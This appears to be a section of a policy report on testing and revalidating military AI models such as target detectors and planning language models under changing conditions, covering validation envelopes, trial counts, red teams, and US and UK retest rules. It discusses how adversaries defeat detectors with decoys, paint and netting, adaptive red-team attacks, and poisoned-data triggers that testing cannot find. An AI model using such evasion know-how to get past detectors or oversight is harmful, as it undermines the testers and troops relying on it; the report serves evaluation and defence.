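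A few confirmed cases can reveal a change that wouldn't show in the model's inputs, however many were collected. In the first section's example, the enemy replaced half of its armed drones with decoys, and the armed share of the tracks fell from 95% to 47.5%. Suppose troops inspect ten randomly chosen wrecks and raise an alarm if three or more were unarmed. They would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time if nothing had changed, and a correct one about 96% of the time after the replacement.

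### Why confidence is a poor substitute

When labels are scarce, a model's average confidence can serve as an estimate of its accuracy, but this estimate can miss a shift. The model calculates its confidence from the input, so confidence stays the same when a concept shift changes the correct answers but not the inputs. Confidence can also stay high when the inputs do change, as it did in the 2021 Air Force test.

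Some methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled data more carefully. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) chose a confidence threshold on labelled data so that the share of examples above it matched the model's accuracy. They then used the share of new examples above the threshold to estimate accuracy on the new data. This worked better than average confidence on many public datasets, but they showed that no such method can work for every shift. Each depends on assumptions about how the data changed, and an opponent has a reason to break them.

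Recalibration can repair confidence scores, but *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* notes that it requires labelled observations from the new environment. The repaired scores therefore describe the detector's reliability against attacks already identified. A modest number of labels may be enough. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, the ranking of the detectors carried over to the new source but the thresholds did not, and the paper recommends setting a new threshold on files from that source without retraining the model.

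### Getting ground truth in a war

Ground truth in war comes from inspecting wreckage, capturing equipment, questioning prisoners, sending people to look, or checking an image against a different kind of source. Behind enemy lines, much of this may have to wait until the fighting ends, and even then people may disagree about what they find.

After NATO's 1999 air campaign in Kosovo, for example, a US Air Force team searched the ground and found 14 destroyed tanks, Newsweek reported in 2000. The Pentagon had claimed about 120 during the war. NATO's own postwar review put the number at 93, and its defenders argued that Serbian forces had taken many wrecks away. Serbian troops had also used decoys, so if developers had labelled training images from the pilots' reports, some decoys would have entered the training set as tanks.

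Independent investigations of civilian harm are another source of confirmed errors, because they examine strikes that the attacker may have recorded as correct. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* uses real incidents to describe how such harm occurs. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq for The New York Times in 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They did not test a model, but a model scored against the coalition's records would have looked far better than it was.

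Recall remains the hardest figure to check, even with random inspections. In the first section's example with rare targets, the model found 18 targets and missed 2 among 19,782 unflagged vehicles. If analysts check 300 of the unflagged vehicles at random and find no targets, up to 1% of the unflagged vehicles, or about 198, could still be targets at the usual 95% confidence level. The model's true recall is 90%, but the check can't rule out a recall as low as 8%.

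A force can get a better estimate by placing known targets where the model will look. If it parks 50 captured or replica vehicles in an area it controls and the model finds 45, recall on those vehicles is 90%, give or take 8 points. The test reliably measures the effect of terrain, weather and sensors, but it covers the enemy's latest disguise only if the testers know what it looks like.

When confirmed labels do arrive, developers can use them to find which of the model's features are no longer reliable. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) checks whether each feature that indicated malware or harmless software in the training data still indicates the same thing in later data. A similar check on a military model might show that a certain radar return no longer indicates a warhead while speed still does. Developers would then know whether to collect more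 examples or look for a different sensor.

### Repainting against retraining

Even a force that immediately notices a new disguise needs time to respond. Suppose the enemy introduces a new paint scheme every T weeks and the defender takes R weeks to field a retrained model. The model is out of date for R/T of the time, or all of it if R is at least as long as T. If the enemy changes schemes every six weeks and retraining and fielding take four, the model is out of date two-thirds of the time.

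How much recall a retraining delay loses depends on how badly the old model performs on new paint. If the paint scheme changes every six weeks, retraining takes four, and recall is 85% on paint the model has learned and 40% on new paint, average recall is 55%. Cutting retraining to two weeks raises it to 70%. But if nobody notices the new paint for two weeks and retraining still takes four, the model is always one scheme behind, and recall stays at 40%.

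Training may be the shortest part of the delay. Before it, someone must find the new vehicles, confirm what they are and label the images. Afterwards, someone must test the new model and deliver it. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes regular retraining on expert-labelled samples as effective but slow and costly. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that most future operations will take place with poor connectivity or none. Such conditions would delay both new footage coming from the front and updated models going to it.

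This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because an army cannot repaint every vehicle overnight. If a new scheme spreads evenly through the fleet over three weeks and the retrained model arrives after four, average recall is about 66% instead of 55%. The defender can also see the scheme while few vehicles have it, but that is when a drift test is least likely to detect the change.

Retraining may also recover less than is assumed in the model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud detectors through four successive periods. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 24% to 30%. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the unchanged version but still declined. Fraud also fell from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases between the second and third periods, but this change is too small to explain most of the loss.

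Opponents can also adapt faster. *Trident* cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection services and revise them until no detector flags them. Truck crews can't test against a secret military model this way. They could test paint on commercial detectors, but a pattern that fools one model may not fool another. CSET's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* warns that attackers will exploit whatever compromise a defender makes between accuracy and robustness, so a defence has to hold up through a whole campaign, not just one attack.

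Defenders can reduce the number of rounds by keeping old examples. A model retrained only on the latest paint scheme may forget earlier ones, which the enemy can then reuse. One retraining method in the Android study described above adds each new year's data to all the earlier data. This protects against repeated disguises but not new ones, and there can be many new ones. *DRIFT* (2026) examines programs that malware uses to generate web addresses for contacting its operators. The number of families of these programs in its dataset grew from 58 in 2017 to 81 by 2023.

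A defender can also train the model on randomly recoloured vehicles so that it relies less on paint and more on shape. If this raises recall on an unseen scheme from 40% to 65%, average recall with the four-week cycle rises from 55% to 72%, a slightly larger gain than halving the cycle would bring. The defender must then check that the new model does not flag more civilian trucks than the old one.

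## How should a validation envelope be written and tested?

A validation envelope should give a model's results separately for each combination of conditions, mark the combinations that nobody has tested, and carry an expiry date. Testing every combination thoroughly would take tens of thousands of trials, even for a simple vehicle detector, so testers have to choose which ones to cover. To estimate how the model will perform in the rest, they need other tests, such as holding back a whole theatre's data from training or letting a red team adapt to the model.

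### Why a good result does not carry over

A theorem from learning theory sets out what has to be true for a good test result to hold in a new setting. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any model h in a class of models,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The model's error in the new setting T, ε_T(h), is at most its error in the old setting S, ε_S(h), plus d(S, T) plus λ. The distance d(S, T) measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. The term λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single model in the class can achieve, so it is small only if one model suits both settings.

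To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest total error. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. Half the distance is, by definition, the largest difference between the settings in how often any two models in the class disagree. The rate at which h and h* disagree can therefore rise by at most that amount from the old setting to the new one. In the old setting, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

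Suppose a detector errs on 5% of test images, half the distance is 20 points, and λ is 4 points. Its error on the new data is then at most 29%, though it may be much lower.

Each term requires different evidence. Developers can measure the old error with ordinary labelled tests. They can estimate the distance using unlabelled images from the new setting, by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If this classifier is wrong 40% of the time, little better than guessing, half the distance is roughly 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 20 points. But λ depends on the correct labels in the new setting, which a force seldom has before it arrives. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) notes that most methods for matching old and new data ignore λ because it is unknown.

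Ignoring λ would be a serious mistake in the first section's example, where decoys cut the armed share of radar tracks from 95% to 47.5%. The tracks look the same as before, so the distance is zero. A model that calls every track armed was wrong 5% of the time and is now wrong 52.5% of the time. These errors add up to 57.5 points, and no other fixed answer has a lower total, so λ is 57.5 points. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a similar three-part structure in the bounds it covers, and warns that removing the distance between the inputs may not be enough.

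The bound is usually too loose to use as a forecast. A classifier can separate pictures of desert from pictures of jungle almost perfectly, which puts half the distance near 100 points, so the bound allows any error rate. Estimating the distance from samples adds a further margin. For models with a complexity score (VC dimension) of 1,000, which is tiny by modern standards, that margin would still be 68 points at 95% confidence with a million images from each setting. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the bound is also practical only if every input has one definite right answer. The radar model was wrong 5% of the time before the enemy introduced any decoys, but the bound would have allowed 15% even with no change of setting.

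Nobody can therefore calculate a useful recall figure for a new theatre from old scores and unlabelled images. Developers need some labelled images from the new theatre, and even a few help with training. Ben-David and colleagues show that if developers give the new setting a weight α in training, the penalty for the mismatch shrinks to (1 − α)(½d + λ). With α at 0.75, the 24 points in the example fall to 6. However, the model then depends heavily on a small sample, which may be unrepresentative by chance.

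### An envelope for an invented detector

Suppose a detector marks armoured vehicles in images for an analyst to check. The force requires at least 80% recall and at most one false alarm per square kilometre. The envelope has six dimensions:

- Terrain: desert, farmland, forest, mountains or town.
- Season: spring, summer, autumn or winter.
- Sensor: drone camera, thermal camera or satellite camera.
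- Deception: none, netting, cut branches, unusual paint, decoys, or netting and decoys together.
- Enemy equipment: the types and versions of vehicle in the test set.
- Data feeds: the image supplier, the processing version and any database that the software reads.

A cell is one combination of these conditions. The table shows five cells, all for the same enemy equipment and data feeds.

| Conditions | Evidence | Recall (95% range) | False alarms per km² | Status |
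|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, summer, drone camera, no deception | 400 vehicles at 12 sites | 92% (89–94%) | 0.3 | Supported |
| Forest, summer, drone camera, no deception | 100 vehicles at 4 sites | 85% (77–91%) | 0.5 | Not yet shown |
| Farmland, summer, drone camera, netting | 60 vehicles at 3 sites | 65% (52–76%) | 0.4 | Fails |
| Farmland, summer, satellite camera, no deception | Simulated images only | Unknown | Unknown | Untested |
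| Forest, winter, thermal camera, netting | None | Unknown | Unknown | Untested |

The detector scored above 80% in forest, but the range extends below 80%, so more tests could still show that it fails there. The table gives false alarms per square kilometre instead of precision. Users can work out precision from their own estimate of enemy numbers.

Each result needs a record of where its evidence came from. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends data cards, which give a dataset's source, when and why it was collected, how developers altered it, and its known limitations. If a dataset's labels later turn out to come from an outdated target database, testers can use the cards to find every cell that relied on them.

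The force can base the expiry date on the model's measured shelf life, but a single date for the whole table would be crude because forests change more slowly than paint. It might accept a result without deception for two years and one with netting for three months.

Conditions near the edge of an envelope need particular care. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest either alerting users as they approach the edge of a system's design domain or adding a safety margin around the expected conditions. They caution that the edge may be hard to detect and that how to validate such a domain is still an open research question. A margin is less useful for a detector than for an aircraft because, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, a learned model's weak spots can be scattered throughout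 its envelope.

### How many trials would it take?

Five terrains, four seasons, three sensors and six deception states make 5 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 360 cells. Suppose the force wants 95% confidence that the detector fails in fewer than 5% of trials in each cell. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of n trials without a failure would be

0.95ⁿ

which first drops below 5% at n = 59. Each cell therefore needs 59 trials without a single failure, and the whole table needs 21,240. With three families of enemy vehicle and two states of the data feeds, the total would be 127,440.

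At 20 trials a day, 21,240 trials would take almost three years, and many of the first results would expire before the last ones arrived. Testers can't save time by counting every frame of a video as a trial, because each trial needs a different vehicle, place or day.

Even a good detector would leave many cells unproven. If its true failure rate were 1% everywhere, it would complete 59 trials in a cell without a failure only 55% of the time, and about 161 of the 360 cells would record at least one failure. Running 93 trials per cell would let testers allow one failure in each and raise the chance of passing to 76%, but it would also raise the total to 33,480 trials. Conversely, if the true failure rate were 5% in every cell, 17 or 18 cells would still pass the 59-trial test by luck.

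A lower standard requires fewer trials. Showing that recall exceeds 80% takes 14 trials per cell without a miss, or 5,040 in all. But a detector with 92% recall would find 14 targets in a row only 31% of the time, so most cells would need a larger sample that allows for some misses.

The practical approach is to leave most cells empty and report them as untested. A force that expects to fight in farmland and forest during the winter needs to test 36 of the 360 cells first, which takes 2,124 trials at the stricter standard.

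### Pairwise designs and what they miss

Software testers also face too many combinations to test them all, and often use pairwise designs, which cover every pair of values from any two dimensions at least once. The detector's four lists contain 119 such pairs. The six deception states and five terrains form 30 of these, and each run covers only one of them, so a design needs at least 30 runs. Thirty are enough, because testers can arrange the seasons and sensors so that the same runs cover all the other pairs.

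A pairwise design works well for faults that appear whenever two settings are combined, but it can miss faults that need three. Suppose netting defeats the thermal camera only in winter. The design includes netting with the thermal camera, netting in winter, and the thermal camera in winter, but it may never include all three in the same run. There are 342 three-way combinations, and 30 runs can include at most 120 of them (35%). Covering all 342 would take at least 120 runs.

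A single run also gives little evidence about a failure rate. If the detector misses 30% of vehicles in some cell, a run with one vehicle will still succeed 70% of the time. Doing each of the 30 runs 59 times would take 1,770 trials and give good evidence about 30 cells, but no direct evidence about the other 330.

Testers can estimate the missing cells with a statistical model, for instance by assuming that the effects of forest and netting add together. The Department of Defense guidebook accepts such methods, known as design of experiments, for estimating average performance. It warns that they rely on performance changing smoothly between the tested points, so they tend to make learned models look more predictable than they are and to miss the worst cases.

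### Holding back a theatre, a period or a sensor

Developers can estimate how much accuracy a model would lose in a new theatre by treating an old theatre as if it were new, but not by running more trials in familiar conditions. With data from five theatres, they train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have held out each one. Brown and colleagues encourage developers to hold out entire categories of data in this way instead of random samples.

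Suppose recall is 91% on random test images, but 83%, 80%, 78%, 74% and 52% on the five held-out theatres. The average of the five, 73%, is a better forecast for a sixth theatre than 91% is, and the 52% shows how low recall could fall. But these are only five results, however many images each theatre supplied. If the sixth theatre is no more unusual than the others, there is still a one in six chance that its recall will be lower than all of theirs.

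The held-out scores measure the training method more than the delivered model, because developers usually retrain on all five theatres before delivery. The scores can also be too high if the developers started from a general vision model that had already been trained on images of the held-out theatre.

Developers can also hold out all the data from one sensor, or the latest months of data, as they do to estimate a shelf life. Testing on a held-out sensor might have given early warning of the Air Force missile detector's failure. The extended operating conditions in the MSTAR radar collection are a milder test of this kind, because the sensor stays the same.

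The Department of Defense guidebook points out that test data too similar to the training data reveal little about new conditions, while data that are too different may make the model fail without teaching anyone much. One solution is to increase the difference in steps. Brown and colleagues recommend robustness curves, which plot performance against the size of a change, such as the share of a vehicle covered by a net. Suppose detector A finds 94% of bare vehicles and 50% of those that are 40% covered, while detector B finds 90% and 80%. Brown and colleagues would prefer B, because it finds many more of the covered vehicles and only slightly fewer of the bare ones. They also advise changing the real scene where possible rather than editing the image, because the edited pixels may not match any effect of a real net.

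All these tests lose their value if developers see the test data. Brown and colleagues suggest that evaluators either give developers unlabelled images and score their answers, or obtain the model and run it themselves. The second method is safer because the images stay secret and evaluators can reuse them. Evaluators can also ask developers to predict the model's score. If the actual score is much lower, the model has probably learned chance details of its training data.

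### The worst cell beside the average

Since an enemy can move its vehicles to wherever the detector is weakest, a test report should give the lowest result beside the average.

However, the lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck. Suppose that true recall is 90% in all 360 cells and testers use 50 vehicles in each. The lowest cell will probably score 76% or less by chance. Testers should therefore repeat the lowest cells with new vehicles and sites. Cells that were only unlucky will mostly score around 90% when retested, and those that stay low are real weaknesses.

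### A red team that adapts

The worst cell in the table is only the worst one that the testers thought of. A red team can look for others by using each result to choose its next attempt. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends such sequential methods for finding failures that lie between the planned test points. For the vehicle detector, a trial could run as follows:

1. The red team receives what an enemy would have, such as vehicles, nets and paint, and learns only which vehicles the detector found.
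2. The team tries disguises within a fixed time and budget, while testers record recall against the best one and the work it took to find.
3. Developers retrain the detector on the disguises from that round.
4. The red team starts again against the retrained detector, for several rounds.
5. A second team, which took no part in the earlier rounds, attacks the final version.

The last step is necessary because developers may have trained the detector to resist only one team's habits. After nine rounds of attack and defence, the Go program resisted the attacks it had met but still lost many games to a separately trained attacker. If recall against the best disguise rises from 35% to 50% and then to 62% over three rounds, but falls to 45% against the second team, the envelope should report 45%.

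The effort behind each success also matters. If the first team needed an afternoon to find a good disguise and the second took three weeks, the retraining was worthwhile even though recall is still low.

A red team that finds nothing provides limited reassurance. If it tries 20 independent disguises and none works, up to 14% of similar disguises could still work, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an enemy who tried 20 of its own would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked.

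The National Academies want red teams and testers to work closely together, because testers can check only for threats that somebody has identified. They consider it impossible to test for every trigger that an attacker might have hidden in a model by poisoning its training data. A red team can search for useful disguises by watching how the detector responds, but a hidden trigger may have no visible effect until someone happens to use it.

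### Simulation and the shortage of wartime data

Testers can use simulation to fill empty cells, but they first need to check the simulator against real results. In the three cells of the table with real tests, recall was 92% on farmland, 85% in forest and 65% with netting. Suppose the simulator predicts 94%, 91% and 84% for these cells, which is 2, 6 and 19 points too high. It is good enough for more farmland without deception, but testers should not use it to fill the other netting cells.

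Simulators built for people or conventional software may not suit a neural network. A pilot might never notice that simulated grass repeats every ten metres, while a network could learn to use the pattern. The Department of Defense guidebook says that simulators validated for conventional systems will probably need new validation for AI, and that current simulations are not ready for tests under realistic mission conditions. If developers train the model in the same simulator that testers use, the model will score higher for having learned the simulator's errors.

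Real data can have a similar flaw if they all come from peacetime. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) encountered this problem in the predictive-maintenance volume of RAND's series *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. They trained models on historical records of A-10C attack aircraft to predict which parts would fail, so that units could take the right spares for 30 days. The models predicted failures better than the Air Force's existing method, but that method did almost as well once it was updated with data.

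Neither result shows that the spares would last through a war. The RAND team concluded that AI cannot make up for the scarcity of wartime data, and that rare failures, which the models cannot estimate well, may become more common in combat. A failure that occurs on one flight in 10,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in a record of 5,000 flights. The team expects regular retraining to help once a war begins, but the first spares kits must leave before then. Testing the model on a held-out base or year cannot fill this gap, because the records do not contain the war it would have to predict.

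### Envelopes for planning tools

The Department of Defense guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy and leaves most of the subject to later editions. An envelope for a language model that drafts plans can follow the same pattern as one for a detector, but its dimensions might include the opponent's doctrine, the deadline, the language of the prompt and the documents the model can read. Five opponents, two deadlines and four languages make 40 cells, or 2,360 trials at 59 per cell. Software could generate that many plans quickly, but an expert would need about 79 hours to judge them at two minutes each, and experts may disagree about which plans are bad.

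Metamorphic tests avoid part of this work. Testers change an input in a way that should either leave the output the same or move it in a known direction, then check whether it does. In the guidebook's example, replacing a word with a synonym should not change a language model's answer. Touchent's translations of a nuclear crisis were in effect a metamorphic test, though a model that always gives the same bad advice would pass such a test.

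### What official guidance asks for

Four American documents contain advice on such tests: the guidebook, the National Academies study, the MIT Lincoln Laboratory principles, and a set of frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024). The frameworks have four parts, which cover the model, its users, its integration with other systems, and operational tests. The guidebook summarises all four parts.

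| Guidance | Tests it emphasises | Difficulty it acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2021 | Varied and unseen data, altered inputs, new sensors and new threats | Large, varied test sets can be expensive |
| National Academies, 2023 | Held-out data, operational tests and red teams | Nobody can test every hidden trigger |
| CDAO, 2024 | Realistic missions, unusual cases and users' understanding | Many factors that affect performance are unknown |
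| Department of Defense guidebook, 2025 | Separate tests of average and worst-case performance | Good measures of how well test data match expected conditions are generally lacking |

One score on familiar data is not enough, according to all the documents, but they give less guidance on how much testing is enough. Brown and colleagues ask for a test set large enough to keep chance variation small, and leave evaluators to weigh the cost against the benefit. Under the guidebook, experts judge whether the test data resemble the intended operating conditions, at least until later tests provide evidence.

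CDAO comes closest to advising testers which cells to choose. It suggests giving priority to unusual cases and to conditions with few training examples, where a model is most likely to surprise its users. This could lead a force to devote its trials to mountain deserts where it will never operate, so testers should also consider where the force is likely to fight.

According to the National Academies, tests based on official requirements will detect an attack if it pushes performance below the required level. What these tests catch therefore depends heavily on how the requirement is worded. If a contract requires 80% recall on average, a detector that finds 95% of vehicles without nets and 30% of those with nets can pass, as long as netted vehicles make up less than 23% of the test set. Requiring 80% recall in each listed cell would expose the failure on netted vehicles.

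CDAO also wants testers to measure "boundary awareness", meaning how well users know a system's limits. It asks them to assess training with ordinary troops, because engineers and specially picked crews may do much better. The strike on the school in Minab shows why users' knowledge of limits should be tested separately. Some staff reportedly expected the software to flag stale information, and a correct statement of its limits would have helped only if they had known about it.

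### Can anyone list what an enemy will do?

An enemy can always invent a new kind of deception. Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in a report for the US Navy, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that a dataset is finite while the events possible in a physical environment usually are not. They add that even a strong guarantee about a system's behaviour within stated bounds depends on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true.

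Mathematical proof does not remove this problem. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that formal methods can sometimes calculate a limit on a trained model's worst errors. Such a proof might show that slight changes in the brightness of any pixels cannot make the detector miss a tank, but it would not cover a camouflage net that changes half the pixels completely.

Kroll and Berzins go too far when they say that performance in real use is necessarily lower than in the laboratory. A detector tested mostly in forest may do better when the war moves into open country. But their main argument is right, and no envelope can guarantee good results against an enemy who is free to innovate.

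An envelope is still useful because only some of its dimensions are open-ended. A force knows its own sensors and can list the terrains and seasons where it may have to fight. These make 60 combinations for the invented detector, and testers can eventually cover the important ones. For deception, the envelope can include a permanent row, marked "untested", for disguises that are not on the list. The red team's results give a rough idea of how soon a determined opponent might find a disguise that works.

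Separate cells also limit how much evidence a force loses when the enemy does something new. If a new type of net appears, the 120 cells that involve netting are in doubt, but the other 240 still apply to vehicles without nets. With only one overall score, the force could not separate the results that still apply from those in doubt.

An envelope can also prevent misplaced trust without predicting how well a model will perform. Maven's success rate dropped to 30% in the Philippines. If nobody had tested it against the green backgrounds there, an accurate envelope would have marked those conditions as untested, and analysts could have treated Maven's detections as guesses until someone checked a sample.

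The validation envelope would also be valuable to the enemy, because it lists the conditions in which the detector fails. The force has to keep the envelope secret but make sure that every operator who depends on the detector knows what is in the envelope. If the force simplifies the table for wider use, it should keep the failing and untested cells, which operators most need to see.

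## When must a fielded model be retested, and what protects its users until then?

A force should retest a model whenever a new theatre, sensor, enemy tactic, data provider or model version takes it outside the conditions it was validated for. American and British rules cover most of these changes but leave officials to judge which are large enough to require a retest. Until the retest is finished, users' main protection is human review of the model's output, but experiments show that people often accept wrong answers from software that is usually right.

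### Triggers in the American directive

A revalidation trigger is a change, named in advance, after which a model must be retested before anyone relies on it. The latest public text of Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not use the term, but it has wording that could apply to changes of theatre, adversary, doctrine and data.

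| Change | Example | Closest words in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre | Maven's move from Afghanistan to the Philippines | "intended operational environments" |
| Sensor | A missile detector given images from almost directly overhead | "changes to the system design" |
| Enemy tactic | Decoys that look like armed drones on radar | "expected adversarial countermeasures" |
| Data provider | A supplier that processes its images differently | "data inputs" |
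| Model version | Retraining, or another company's language model | "system algorithms" |
| Use | A vehicle detector used to confirm kills | "intended mission sets" |

An autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, generally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The service that owns the weapon must monitor whether other changes in its design or surroundings are large enough to require more tests. Safeguards are weakest for changes in data inputs. Officials must verify before fielding that somebody is monitoring the inputs, but a new image supplier does not by itself require a new approval.

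The directive gives no figure for "substantially". A force could set a threshold using the validation envelope, for example by counting a change as substantial if it moves the weapon into an untested cell or lowers recall below the required level. Each trigger also needs a person responsible for noticing the change and a rule for what operators may do until the retest is complete. Some changes have no clear date. For example, an AI agent that keeps a memory of past work can change without a new version, so it also needs retests at fixed intervals.

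The directive covers only weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, so a reconnaissance drone's detector may fall outside it even if its detections lead to strikes. Whether the directive covers Maven is disputed. Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to support Ukraine, agreed that Maven was a weapons system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that targeting software should count as a weapon in its own right, which would require a new definition. If Maven counted as a semi-autonomous weapon, in which an operator selects the targets, it would have to meet the directive's testing rules but would not need the senior approvals.

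Officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Congress addressed notification of these waivers in a section of the defence act for 2026 that AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises.

The directive's text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and no new version appears to be public.

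### British policy and the legal review of weapons

British policy covers more kinds of software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to weapons, object recognition in surveillance, and tools that develop courses of action. Those responsible for AI systems must reduce the risk of unexpected harm from them "as they learn, change or are redeployed". This wording is broad enough to cover a new version or a new theatre.

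The policy is more specific about civilian robots and autonomous vehicles bought for military use. Staff must identify how military conditions differ from those the designers planned for, and test for any drop in performance. The policy is weaker on existing models given a new purpose, although these are especially likely to meet unfamiliar data. Units "should" follow it as far as possible in such cases, and in JSP 936 "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The ministry describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. *Principles into Practice*, a British discussion card that refers to the policy, adds that users should regularly assess a fielded system, report malfunctions and act on the reports.

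Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, imposes a separate legal duty. A state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review before the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

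Article 36 does not say when a retrained model becomes a new weapon. In its 2006 guide to Article 36 reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review weapons again after modifying them. Lawyers might have to review the same drone every few weeks if they counted every retraining as a modification, and might never review it again if they counted only new hardware.

A reasonable compromise is to record which test results the lawyers relied on, and to reopen their review if any of those results moves outside agreed limits. Suppose they approved a drone because its detector wrongly flagged 1 civilian truck in 1,000. If a new theatre raises the rate to 1 in 50, they need to review the drone again, even though it and its software have not changed. An update that keeps the rate at 1 in 1,000 and the other recorded results within agreed limits need not reopen the review.

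### When the language model's supplier changes

In 2026, a dispute over permitted uses disrupted the Pentagon's supply of language models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Anthropic insisted on being able to limit the use of its model, Claude, for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

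The department has authorised more suppliers, but no public account appears to show which models took over which of Claude's tasks in Maven, when they did so, or what tests they passed first. Kane and Chaudhry say that the department had not matched the expansion with more evaluation staff or infrastructure.

More replacements could follow. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy, and waivers last at most a year. That may be enough time to test a replacement if the work starts immediately. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary of the memorandum, also mentions limits on a supplier's ability to "materially modify" an AI system. Without such limits, a supplier could change the model without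 the testers knowing they need to retest it.

Replacing the language model leaves the data feeds and staff unchanged, so some of the old test evidence still applies. The old model's error rates do not carry over, however, and prompts written for it may not suit the new one. In Touchent's nuclear crisis experiment, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet when both received the same English prompt about a contest their side was sure to win. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These rates date from 2025 and are out of date, but their spread shows how much can depend on the choice of model.

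A more accurate replacement model still makes new errors. Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 archived intelligence questions correctly and the new one answers 920. If their errors are independent, the new model gets 72 questions wrong that the old one got right. Staff who have learned where the old model fails will not expect those errors. Before anyone acts on the new model's answers, testers can find these errors by running both models on the same questions and examining every disagreement.

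Maven had already lost a supplier. Kraus reports that Google ended its contract in 2019, and that another company maintained Maven's algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. The algorithms did not change when their maintainer left, so a change in version number would not have triggered a retest. But with nobody to retrain them, they would have become more outdated with each change in the enemy's equipment.

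### Fast updates or careful tests?

Supporters of rapid updates point out that an old model can be more dangerous than a new one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In the example of an enemy that repaints its trucks every six weeks, cutting the retraining time from four weeks to two raised average recall from 55% to 70%. Directive 3000.09 also calls for testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

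The department's AI strategy of January 2026 put this argument into practice. Kane and Chaudhry report that it required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry accept that many barriers needed to be removed. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and the supplier may replace the model several times in that period.

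They object that the department has weakened its ability to find out whether the new models work. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half and gave it seven days to carry out the change. He justified the cut by saying that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The cuts matter for retesting because, under Directive 3000.09, the same office directs data collection and further tests after a weapon's initial operational tests.

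No public evidence links the cuts to a particular failure, but there are signs that monitoring was already patchy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on only 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, though some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

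In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) raised a further danger of compressed testing. An adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. Such an adversary could gain more from a single error in the right place than from a general fall in the weapon's accuracy.

The department has proposed another way of judging new systems. A letter of 19 October 2026 on its autonomous warfare programme, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, says that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". Combat is the only test against the real enemy, and the plan to let each theatre choose its own systems fits the evidence that models perform differently in different places. But combat often provides little ground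 truth for checking whether a system worked, and the troops who use it suffer the consequences of its first failures.

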